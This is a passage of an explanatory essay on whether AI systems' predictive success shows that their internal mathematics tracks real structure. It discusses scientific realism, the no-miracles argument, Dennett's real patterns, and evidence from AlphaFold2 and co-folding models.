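# Does an AI system's predictive success show that its internal mathematics tracks real structure?

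## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that make predictions from regularities in large bodies of data. They now predict the folded shapes of proteins, next week's weather and the next word of a text with great accuracy, but people disagree about what that accuracy shows. A network may predict well because the mathematics inside it mirrors the organisation of its subject matter, or it may only fit recurring patterns, in which case nothing inside it need resemble the world. Philosophers and scientists have argued for more than a century about the broader question of what a theory's success proves.

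Planetary motion gives a simple version of it. Take the Earth, treat its orbit as a circle, and write down where it is today, where it was yesterday and where it was the day before. One quadratic curve in each coordinate passes through those three positions, and following the curve one step further gives a rule for tomorrow:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = 3x_t - 3x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}$$

The quadratic rule contains no Sun, mass or gravity, yet it predicts the Earth's position tomorrow to within about 800 kilometres, a small fraction of the Earth's diameter. Newton's law of gravitation also predicts that position, and it seems to explain why the planet goes there. The two predictions diverge further ahead. The quadratic misses by some 90 million kilometres after three months, and after a year it puts the Earth about as far from the Sun as Uranus, when the planet should be back where it started.

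Astronomers commonly use combinations of Chebyshev polynomials to represent high-precision tables of planetary positions, as Fu (2018) notes. MathWorks' *NASA JPL Development Ephemerides (DE441)* describes one set of files in which each polynomial typically covers 32 days. But astronomers first calculate the positions by numerically integrating equations of motion, and then store the results in the polynomials.

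Johannes Kepler's seventeenth-century discovery that planets move on ellipses falls between the quadratic and Newton's laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of prediction without explanation. The ellipses gave nearly perfect positions, but they did not explain why orbits have that shape or help with any other kind of problem. Newton derived the ellipses from laws that also apply to everything else with mass. A network's accuracy over a short stretch will not show whether it resembles the quadratic, Kepler's ellipses or Newton's laws.

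### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its input is a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say, or the coordinates of a planet) and so is its output. In between sit layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With a single layer between input and output, the whole network is

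$$f_\theta(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the constants, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers together. Large networks have many more layers and up to billions of weights, or more, and some have further kinds of machinery, but they are still functions of this general sort.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random values. A program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as one number, the loss (often the squared difference). Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program shifts all the weights a little that way:

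$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

with $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. It does this over and over. Developers keep some examples back as test data, to check that the network can do more than reproduce the examples it trained on.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a tiny network of this kind, with about 700 adjustable numbers, on 262,144 points sampled from an artificial landscape with a peak and a crater. The surface it produced resembles the original from a distance. Close up, it consists of flat facets joined at the edges, because the nonlinear function bends only at zero. Freeborn concludes that neural networks, taken literally, are "sophisticated curve fitters". But Newton's law also yields a curve, so calling a network a curve fitter leaves open what sort of calculation produces the curve.

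A network's "internal mathematics" includes its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, the numbers its units produce as it turns a particular input into an output. It also includes the geometry of activation space. If a layer has 768 units, its activations for one input are 768 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. One can then ask which inputs lie close together in that space, or whether moving in some direction corresponds to a change in some property of what the input describes.

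*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on simulated orbits. To turn positions into tokens, the training set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of 768 numbers. These numbers were random at the start, so before training, the lists for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. If training had produced a good map of space, some direction in the 768 dimensions would have matched the true coordinate almost perfectly. The best direction that Liu and colleagues found scored about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. A circular orbit plotted on this internal map broke up into four fuzzy clumps, even though the network predicted orbits very accurately.

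### Three questions that people run together

Suppose a researcher claims that a network trained on orbits has gravitational force inside it. This claim raises at least three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

The question is whether a network's internal mathematics matches structure in the world. Structure means the pattern of relations among a thing's parts, whatever those parts are. The target is the part of the world that a model's makers want it to predict or describe. A network tracks structure if relations among its internal states correspond to relations in the target and its outputs depend on that correspondence. The second condition matters because a correspondence that does not affect the outputs cannot explain why they are good.

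Does the researcher's description match structure in the network? Someone could know everything about planets and still get this wrong, because it is a question about the network. Researchers often read a property out of activations with a probe, a small model that they train for that one job. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions of a system's state may be readable from the same activations, in which case researchers cannot tell from a probe which one the network uses. Researchers might also miss structure that the network tracks, because probing requires knowing what to look for, as Liu and colleagues concede about their own method.

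Whether either match amounts to understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and measurements on networks will not settle that. Someone could accept that a network computes the right force in the right way and still deny that it understands gravity, because they think understanding requires something more. Freeborn complains that researchers have tended to argue about stand-ins, such as whether networks generalise or merely memorise, without saying what they mean by understanding.

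### Realism, instrumentalism and the record of past theories

Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for this debate to discuss scientific theories. Scientific realism is the view that successful science describes the world, including its unobservable parts, at least approximately as it is. "Unobservable" means out of reach of the unaided senses, so planets count as observable and protons do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* separates three realist commitments: that the world science investigates exists independently of minds, that scientific claims about it are literally true or false, and that the best of these claims amount to knowledge.

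Instrumentalism is the view that a theory or model is a tool for prediction, and that its success gives no reason to believe its claims about unobservable things. Traditional instrumentalists also denied that such claims had any literal meaning. An instrumentalist can use Newton's law of gravitation while regarding gravitational force as just an aid to calculation.

The best-known argument for realism is the no-miracles argument, named after the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark that on any other view, the success of science would be a "miracle". Informally, the argument is that the great accuracy of the best theories is unsurprising if they are approximately true but an absurdly large coincidence if they are far from the truth, so one should prefer the explanation that doesn't require the coincidence. Philosophers have since disputed whether the argument holds when stated in terms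 of probabilities, but the intuition is strong, and it applies to AI almost unchanged, with "network" in place of "theory".

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with historical counterexamples. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanatory contexts, led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope, and then listed a dozen successful, well-confirmed theories whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. One is the caloric theory of heat. Lavoisier, Laplace and others explained conduction, radiation and the role of heat in chemical reactions by treating heat as a subtle fluid, which does not exist. Laudan also thought that a theory could refer to something real and still be unsuccessful. Continents do move, but Alfred Wegener's theory that they move was a conspicuous failure for some thirty years.

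Cases like caloric are the basis for the pessimistic induction, which holds that many successful theories of the past were false about what lies beneath the observations, so today's successful theories are probably false about it too. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, there are six whose central terms do not. This induction is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions where the ratio comes from and how to count theories, and objects that the argument ignores how much better the evidence is for current theories than for, say, the four humours. The philosopher Stathis Psillos reads Laudan as making the more modest point that if false theories can succeed, success alone does not justify inferring truth. This version needs no ratio, and it is the one relevant to neural networks.

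Realists such as Psillos and Philip Kitcher reply that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it, and that these parts tended to survive into later theories while the others were discarded. Structural realists hold that what survives is structure. The philosopher Kyle Stanford suspects that this reply relies on hindsight, because realists use today's theory to decide both which old claims were true and which ones produced the success. Psillos answers that one can identify what produced a theory's success without looking at what replaced it. Historians cannot settle the dispute by rerunning eighteenth-century chemistry with part of the theory removed, but researchers can do something like that with a network by altering an internal part and checking whether the predictions get worse.

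### Real patterns

A successful prediction must rely on some pattern, even if that pattern is not a law of nature. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a test for whether such a pattern is real. He was asking whether beliefs are real or only a useful fiction, but he introduces the test with an example made of dots.

Dennett's example is a frame of ten rows with ninety dots in each. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. His program printed six such frames with different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Sending the rule for the bars, plus a list of the dots that break it, may take far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern in the data as real if there is a description more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

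Noise makes the description by bars longer, because each wrong dot has to be recorded as an exception to the rule. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, so twenty wrong dots add 200 bits, and the saving is still large. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of exceptions takes 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to list every dot without a rule. A more efficient code reduces the exceptions to about 730 bits, so the bars are still real as long as the rule itself is short. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code saves anything. In Dennett's noisiest frame, the description by bars is no better than a list of every dot, even though the same program printed that frame and the others.

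A pattern can be real in this sense even if people can't see it. Dennett notes that if the same bits are regrouped and written in another notation, the bars become practically invisible to people, though a creature with different senses might spot them at once. A network could therefore use real patterns that no human has noticed.

The test is also fairly easy to pass. The three-day rule for the Earth passes because recording one coordinate of the Earth's position to the nearest kilometre takes about 28 bits from scratch, but about 11 as a correction to the rule's guess. The rule captures a real pattern, roughly that planets do not change course suddenly, but nothing about gravity. Freeborn, who applies Dennett's idea to neural networks, adds the requirement that a pattern support predictions clearly better than chance, which the rule also meets. It is also disputed whether shortness of description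 is the right test. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's picture of simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour.

### Distribution shift and inductive bias

A pattern can be real in one dataset and absent from another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with elephants: a model that has fitted curves to the behaviour of grey elephants may go wrong on a pink one, whereas $F = ma$ holds for elephants of any colour. They speculate that coping with radical shifts requires a grasp of the governing mechanism. Test data often don't reveal the problem, because developers tend to draw them from the same source as the training data, so a network that would fail on a pink elephant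 can score almost perfectly on a thousand unseen grey ones.

What a model does with the pink elephant depends partly on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, has a neat example. Suppose some data points fall on a straight line, and fit them with a long polynomial, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$. A great many settings of the coefficients $w_j$ go through every point exactly, most of them swinging about wildly in between. Now add to the loss a penalty that grows with the power of $x$:

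$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The wild curves are still available, but they have become expensive, and training settles on the straight line.

Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others. Vafa and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says, loosely, that if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. Limited data always fit more than one function, so which one a network learns also depends on its design, the training procedure and how the data are fed in. If Newton's law and a patchwork of local rules agree on every orbit in a training set, the inductive bias determines which one the network learns.

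There are four main views of what a network's predictive success shows. The first is that the best explanation for the success is that the network represents the world accurately. The second is that success shows only that familiar patterns have recurred. The third is that networks capture structure and nothing more, and the fourth is that representation depends on how people use a model. The main disagreements are about whether accurate prediction requires the right law, whether the structure researchers find inside a network is really there, and whether agreement between separately trained networks is evidence about the world.

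## The view that success is best explained by accurate representation

The no-miracles argument, applied to neural networks, is that a network that badly misrepresented its subject would be very unlikely to predict it well, so a network that predicts well probably represents its subject accurately. The philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel worked out this version in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024). Their main example is AlphaFold2, the protein-folding network that DeepMind published in 2021.

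They argue that anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for scientific theories should accept it for many AI systems too, but they do not argue that it is sound. They admit that someone who finds it absurd that AlphaFold2 contains an accurate picture of proteins could take this as a reason to reject the argument for physics as well. Realists who accept the argument for AI must also accept an odd result. Scientists often train a network because they want forecasts and don't much care how it produces them, which is an instrumentalist's attitude, yet they may end up with an accurate representation of their subject that none of them aimed for or can read.

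### The base-rate fallacy

Let $S$ stand for "the theory is successful" and $A$ for "the theory is approximately true". The argument's premises are that a theory is likely to succeed if it is approximately true ($P(S \mid A)$ is high) and unlikely to succeed if it is not ($P(S \mid \neg A)$ is low). The conclusion is that a successful theory is probably approximately true ($P(A \mid S)$ is high).

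For a single theory this does not follow. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and only 10 theories in every 1,000 are approximately true. Nine of those ten will succeed, but so will 99 of the other 990, and a successful theory then has a one-in-twelve chance of being approximately true. Bayes's theorem shows what the premises leave out:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}$$

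The premises of the no-miracles argument don't specify $P(A)$, the base rate of approximately true theories. Ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy, like concluding from a positive test alone that a patient probably has a rare disease. Dieks (2024), in *The probabilistic no-miracle argument*, also treats the fallacy as a possible weakness of the case for realism. A realist could add a premise that the base rate is reasonably high, but anti-realists deny this.

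Rowbottom and colleagues borrow a repair from the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann. Instead of looking at one theory, take a whole field of theories and find out what share of them succeed. Call that share $s$. Write $p$ for the unknown share that are approximately true, $a$ for the chance that one of these succeeds, and $b$ for the chance that one of the others does. Every success in the field comes from one group or the other, so

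$$s = ap + b(1-p)$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

Nobody can observe $p$ directly, but people can count successes, and the count now constrains the base rate. The probability that a successful theory is approximately true is then

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{ap}{s}$$

In the AI version the field consists of the predictive AI systems that scientists use, and $A$ becomes "the system accurately represents its target".

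Rowbottom and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$. The base rate is then $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and the probability that a successful system is accurate is $0.9 \times 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75$. In a field of 1,000 systems, 250 would be accurate, and 225 of those would succeed, along with 75 of the 750 inaccurate systems. So the argument can work even in a field where most attempts fail.

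Estimating $s$ is harder than this calculation makes it look. Research groups rarely publish the networks that didn't work, so an estimate from the literature will be too high. The calculation also wrongly treats a system such as AlphaFold2 as a random draw from its field.

### How often inaccurate networks succeed

The worse problem is $b$. Keep the other two numbers as they were, with 30% of all systems succeeding and 90% of accurate ones, and vary only the chance that an inaccurate system succeeds:

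| Chance that an inaccurate system succeeds | Share of all systems that are accurate | Chance that a successful system is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

If inaccurate systems succeed a quarter of the time instead of a tenth, only about 69 of the 300 successful systems would be accurate, which reverses the conclusion. The raw count of successes can't rule this out, because it is 300 in every row of the table. To measure $b$, someone would have to identify inaccurate systems by some means other than their failure to predict.

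Rowbottom and colleagues do not try to determine the value of $b$, but they find it natural that the value is low for many successful systems. They imagine an AlphaFold2 that systematically misrepresented proteins, for example by proposing geometrically impossible shapes. Such a system would be unlikely to do well, but a network can fail to represent its target accurately without systematically misrepresenting it. It may contain many correlations that hold for the proteins biologists usually study, but nothing about why they hold. Similarly, the quadratic rule for the Earth's orbit omits gravity rather than misrepresenting it.

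Laudan's counterexamples, such as caloric, are a reason to suspect that $b$ is not tiny for theories either. The frequency version therefore leaves the realist's old dispute unresolved, but shifts it from the base rate to how easy it is to succeed without being accurate. That is progress, because researchers can study this question experimentally in networks. They can change something that an accurate representation would have to reflect, and check whether the predictions change as they should.

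### Truth, intentions and theories

Even with the probabilities settled, the argument may not apply to networks at all. Newton's theory can be approximately true because people can state it in sentences, but AlphaFold2 stores numbers, and it is hard to see how a table of numbers could be true.

Rowbottom and colleagues answer that truth is only one kind of accurate representation. A map is neither true nor false, but it can be accurate or inaccurate in showing the Nile as 4,100 miles long. They add that many philosophers of science already regard theories as collections of models, and that people call models accurate or inaccurate more readily than true or false. The traditional argument should therefore refer to accuracy instead of truth. This seems right, though the change matters little.

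Whether a network can represent anything is a harder question. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that a model represents its target because scientists intend it to. He argued that similarity alone isn't enough, partly because any two things are similar in some respect, so someone has to specify which similarities count. Similarity also runs in both directions, but representation doesn't have to, since a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing the portrait.

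Rowbottom and colleagues accept both points but think that they require only aboutness, not an agent with intentions. A model can be about its target without the target being about the model, and it can be about only some parts of the target. Philosophers of mind have several theories of how a brain state can be about something without anyone deciding that it should be. Some appeal to what normally causes the state, some to a match between the structure of inner and outer states, and some to the function the state has acquired through evolution or learning. All of these theories allow that a network's states could be about something too. Training has shaped AlphaFold2's internal states to perform a task, and Rowbottom and colleagues argue that its success with real proteins would be mysterious if those states had no content.

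The reply depends on whether the theories it borrows are correct. The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2021 that without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best metaphorical. The dispute matters because, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), the dominant approach in the philosophy of modelling holds that people can learn about a target from a model only if the model represents it. On that approach, a network that represents nothing could not support surrogative inference, which is reasoning about a target by reasoning about a model that stands in for it.

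Another objection is that AlphaFold2 contains nothing identifiable as a theory of proteins. Rowbottom and colleagues reply with a case from astronomy. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier predicted an unseen planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Besides Newton's laws, he needed observations of the known planets, estimates of their masses, a model that treated planets as points, and mathematical approximations. He also assumed that there was only one unseen planet, and guessed its distance using the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule that puts each of the outer planets roughly twice as far from the Sun as the one before. The prediction succeeded through all of these together, so Rowbottom and colleagues take the no-miracles argument to support the accuracy of the whole combination. The argument can support the accuracy of a whole network in the same way, whether or not any part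 of it looks like a theory.

But the Titius–Bode law is wrong. It puts Neptune at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true figure is about 30. Le Verrier's success therefore depended partly on a bad assumption and some luck. An argument about accuracy "on the whole" can tolerate this, but it doesn't identify which parts are accurate. Historians can examine Le Verrier's assumptions and say which were sound, whereas nobody has a list of AlphaFold2's. Rowbottom and colleagues concede that their argument, if sound, shows that AlphaFold2 represents its target accurately but not how.

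### Van Fraassen's selection explanation

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of scientific realism, explained the success of science without appealing to truth. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories still in use are successful ones, just as the species alive today are the ones that survived. This explanation fits neural networks even better than theories, since training selects a network's weights only for predictive success.

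The philosopher Jarrett Leplin replied with a comparison to tennis. Wimbledon eliminates weaker players, which explains why the final has good players in it, but not why these two people are good at tennis. The explanation for that has to include things such as their technique and fitness, which they would have had even if they had never entered.

Rowbottom and colleagues make the same point about AlphaFold2. Its training history explains how DeepMind came to have a successful network. But an identical network that simply appeared on DeepMind's servers, with no history, would predict just as well, and something about its present state would have to explain its success.

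Leplin is right that something must explain the success, but his reply does not establish what it is. One tennis player may reach the final with an all-round game and another with an enormous serve, and nobody could tell which is which from the draw alone. Likewise, a successful network must have some property that makes it succeed, but accurate representation is only one candidate. Selection leaves a gap in the explanation when a network succeeds on examples that differ from those it trained on, since nobody selected it for those. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, think this gap is smaller than it looks, because most new inputs repeat patterns that training had already selected for.

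### Quasi-representation

Two of the three philosophers have since weakened their conclusion that a successful network contains representations. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) argue instead that it contains quasi-representations, which they define as things that would count as representations if they were about something. A talk on the same idea, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, presents it as a response to two doubts about whether the earlier AI argument was as plausible as the traditional one.

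A crack in a rock can illustrate the difference between matching something's shape and being about it. Suppose the crack has, by chance, the same shape as a nearby river. It is not about the river, because nobody drew it and nothing connects the two. A walker could still copy its shape onto paper and use the copy to find the next bend, so the crack has whatever makes a map useful for this purpose.

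The change removes the dispute about intentions, because a philosopher who thinks only people can make one thing stand for another can still accept that a network has quasi-representations. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say the new argument is also compatible with anti-realism, because one can understand quasi-representation in a thin way. Their example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather.

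The argument is easier to support if its conclusion is weakened from accurate representation to quasi-representation. Anything that accurately represents its target also quasi-represents it, so quasi-representation must be at least as common. Some systems that counted as successful but inaccurate now count in the argument's favour, so $b$ falls. But $b$ may fall to nearly zero only because the property has become nearly trivial. If every internal regularity that helps a network predict counts as a quasi-representation, then success guarantees quasi-representation, and an instrumentalist has no reason to object. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend the argument against the charge of triviality. But Pizzochero and Ratti take quasi-representations to be close to Dennett's real patterns, and on that reading the charge has some force, since even the quadratic rule would qualify.

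Pizzochero and Ratti also object that a network picks up regularities of the instruments that recorded its data along with those of the target. The two are hard to tell apart inside an opaque network, so success on unseen inputs does not show that the network has quasi-represented the target in particular. They would accept success on inputs that differ substantially from the training data as better evidence.

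### The same argument for a network's activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the causal mechanisms inside networks, also use no-miracles reasoning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it first to the network and then to researchers' claims about it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same argument about networks as Rowbottom and colleagues. They compare networks to theories because networks condense data and then predict new cases. They argue that networks' success at image recognition, Go and programming would be miraculous if the networks' internal states did not at least roughly correspond to things in the world. They conclude that activations in well-trained networks represent real things, and that the calculations on those activations are a useful guide to how the subject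 matter works.

They are stricter than Rowbottom and colleagues about what counts as a representation. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property:

- The activations carry information about the property, so that a probe can read it.
- The network uses the information. If researchers remove it, performance on the task gets worse.
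- The activations can misrepresent. If researchers copy in activations from an input that has the property, the network becomes more likely to treat the present input as having it too.

A prediction record alone does not satisfy any of these conditions, but researchers can test each one. Testing the last two requires intervening on the network as well as observing it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to researchers' explanations of how a network does something. Such an explanation might predict the network's outputs perfectly and still describe the wrong procedure, as two people can get the same sum right by different methods. They therefore say that the explanation should also predict the activations at each layer, and that those activations should pass the three tests. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if explanations regularly did this while being wrong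 about the mechanism. They cite an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) as one that may meet the standard. They also grant that some other explanations are worse at predicting the activations at each layer, and that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak.

This application is the more convincing of the two because researchers can check $b$, how often a wrong explanation would pass. They can test deliberately wrong explanations or build a network whose mechanism they already know. Nobody can do the same for the claim that a network mirrors the world in a field where people don't yet know how the world works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make that claim without assigning any probabilities. They acknowledge in passing that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics, but the argument needs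 an estimate of how often that happens.

### How AlphaFold2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence. It was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes found by experiment.

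AlphaFold2 relies heavily on evolutionary information. Along with a protein's sequence, it receives an alignment, a list of related sequences from other organisms arranged so that corresponding residues are in the same column. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, because a change in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Two columns that vary together are therefore a clue that the residues are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

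AlphaFold2's calculation has two main stages. The first, the Evoformer, uses the sequence and alignment to produce two tables of numbers. One describes the residues and their evolutionary relatives, and the other describes how each pair of residues is likely to be positioned relative to each other. The second stage, the structure module, turns these tables into positions for the protein's backbone and side chains, and refines them step by step. AlphaFold2 can also use known shapes of similar proteins as templates, and it learned during training to disregard some of them.

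AlphaFold2 became famous at CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have determined but not yet released. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

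Rowbottom and colleagues think that the Evoformer's tables accurately represent protein structure. A human scientist could use the tables to narrow down a protein's possible shapes, and if they were systematically wrong, the structure module would be unlikely to get the shape right. That is plausible, and if it is right, AlphaFold2 tracks structure in proteins. But part of the credit belongs to the designers, who built in some of the geometry of ordinary space so that AlphaFold2 did not have to learn it. For example, they built in the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

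### Evidence that AlphaFold2 learned some physics

In a living cell, physical forces pull the chain towards a shape with low energy, without the use of an alignment. One can picture the possible shapes as a landscape in which height stands for energy. Predicting the fold involves two problems: knowing the height at any given point (the energy function), and finding a low point in an enormous landscape (the search).

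Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function. On their account, it uses the alignment of evolutionarily related sequences to find the right region of possible structures, then uses the learned function to find the energy minimum there. This would explain why its accuracy drops considerably without evolutionary data, even though the sequence and the laws of physics determine the fold. But a network that had learned no physics would also be less accurate without those data, so the drop alone doesn't favour their account.

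Roney and Ovchinnikov's main test was to have AlphaFold rank candidate structures for a protein by quality. Ranking is a sensible choice because AlphaFold doesn't have to search for structures. It only has to judge which of the supplied candidates are better, which is what an energy function is for. Roney and Ovchinnikov describe AlphaFold's rankings as state of the art.

Good ranking may not require physics. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), an overview of CASP16, a later round of the competition, describes a similar task in which teams had to pick the five most accurate structures out of several thousand for each protein. Many of the more successful methods relied on a confidence score that came with the structures, but some independent methods also did well, including one based on Voronoi tessellation, which divides space into cells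 around points. The best of these typically scored only about 0.05 below the best available structure, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Apparently, a score can be good for identifying protein-like shapes without having much to do with the forces that produce them.

Other evidence comes from altering the network. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) reports, based on systematic perturbations of the Evoformer's weights, that they encode information about the shapes a protein can take beyond the single one AlphaFold2 normally predicts. It also notes that AlphaFold2 comes close to experimental accuracy on proteins with no close structural relatives in the Protein Data Bank, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its 93 million weights are a lookup table of solved structures. But the paper describes what a network might learn as the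 "physical and evolutionary patterns" that govern folding, and a network could learn far more about the evolutionary patterns than the physical ones.

AlphaFold2 has also been useful in the search for drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) reports that searches for new molecules that bind to a protein found about as many good ones using AlphaFold2's structures as using experimental structures. The AlphaFold2 structures had looked worse in earlier analyses of known cases. The results may differ because AlphaFold2 sometimes finds a low-energy shape other than the one experimenters recorded, and this shape suits different molecules. If so, that would support Roney and Ovchinnikov's view. But the searches used separate physics-inspired scoring functions to judge the fit, so some of the physics came from outside the network.

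### Evidence that it did not

The most direct tests of learned physics alter a protein so that the forces change, then check whether the prediction changes accordingly. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters et al., 2025) applies this test to co-folding models, a newer family that includes AlphaFold3. These networks predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. The ligand usually binds in a pocket on the protein, where charges attract and the shapes fit.

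Masters and colleagues mutated the residues lining the pocket, or altered chemical groups on the ligand, so that the ligand should no longer fit. The networks still consistently favoured the original arrangement, often putting the ligand in the pocket even where charges clearly opposed it or there was no room for its atoms. Some predictions moved the ligand partway out, so the changes had some effect.

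A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, so the ligand's presence in the prediction proves little. Its location is stronger evidence against learned physics. A network that calculated forces, even roughly, would not be expected to keep placing the ligand in a pocket that the mutations had spoiled. That behavior is what we would expect if the network had learned where this ligand usually goes in this kind of protein. The same networks score highly on ordinary benchmarks, which suggests that a model can succeed in the usual conditions without accurately representing the forces. This makes it hard to infer learned physics from success.

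*The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) takes such examples to suggest that co-folding models interpolate within their training data. It also reports that scores derived from their predictions often rank bad protein designs highly, because the designs look right overall and the scores miss subtle incompatibilities. This is hard to reconcile with a learned energy function, which should penalize a bad fit. The paper also points to worse results on longer proteins, on the grounds that the physics is the same at any length. That argument is weaker, because a longer chain has vastly more possible shapes, so the search would be harder even with a perfect energy function.

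Fold-switching proteins provide a different test. Most proteins have one stable shape, but these can change between two with the same sequence, so a network with a good energy function should score both shapes well. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AlphaFold-based methods succeeded on only one of seven such targets from outside the training set. Because the sample is small, this result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. Regardless of the sample size, AlphaFold2 in some cases predicted structures that contradicted strong evolutionary signals in its input alignment. The paper attributes this to memorisation. It is a problem for Roney and Ovchinnikov in particular, because on their account the alignment guides the search.

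These results concern different networks. Roney and Ovchinnikov studied how AlphaFold assesses single proteins, while Masters and colleagues studied how later networks place ligands. A network could have a rough representation of which protein shapes are stable and a poor one of what binds to them. Protein language models, which train on sequences alone, much as a chatbot trains on text, are similarly uneven. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), these models are given no information about the chemistry of amino acids, yet they group residues by electric charge and by whether they repel water. They also recover which residues touch in the folded protein. Researchers have found features inside them for active sites and for disulfide bonds, which are chemical links between parts of a chain. The review nonetheless concludes that such a model does not represent the forces that drive folding.

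Whether AlphaFold2 accurately represents its target depends on what the target is. Rowbottom and colleagues make a similar point about the textbook pendulum, which is an inaccurate model of the pendulum in a real grandfather clock but an accurate model of how a pendulum's period depends on its length and on gravity. If AlphaFold2's target is the relation between natural sequences and their shapes, its record on unfamiliar proteins is good evidence that it represents much of that relation. If the target is the physics of folding, $b$ is the probability of predicting well without representing the forces correctly, and tests by Masters and colleagues suggest that $b$ is not small.

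## The view that success shows only that familiar patterns recur

A weather network that forecasts 31 °C for Tuesday outputs a number, with no claim about what air is or why it warms up. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call such outputs "naked predictions" and argue that their success favours anti-realism over scientific realism. Philosophers have usually assumed that scientists deduce predictions from a theory, so a correct prediction supports the theory's claims about what exists. But networks can predict well in fields that have no adequate theory, and they can do without a good theory where one exists. If prediction does not need theory, then successful prediction is no longer evidence for a theory's claims about what exists.

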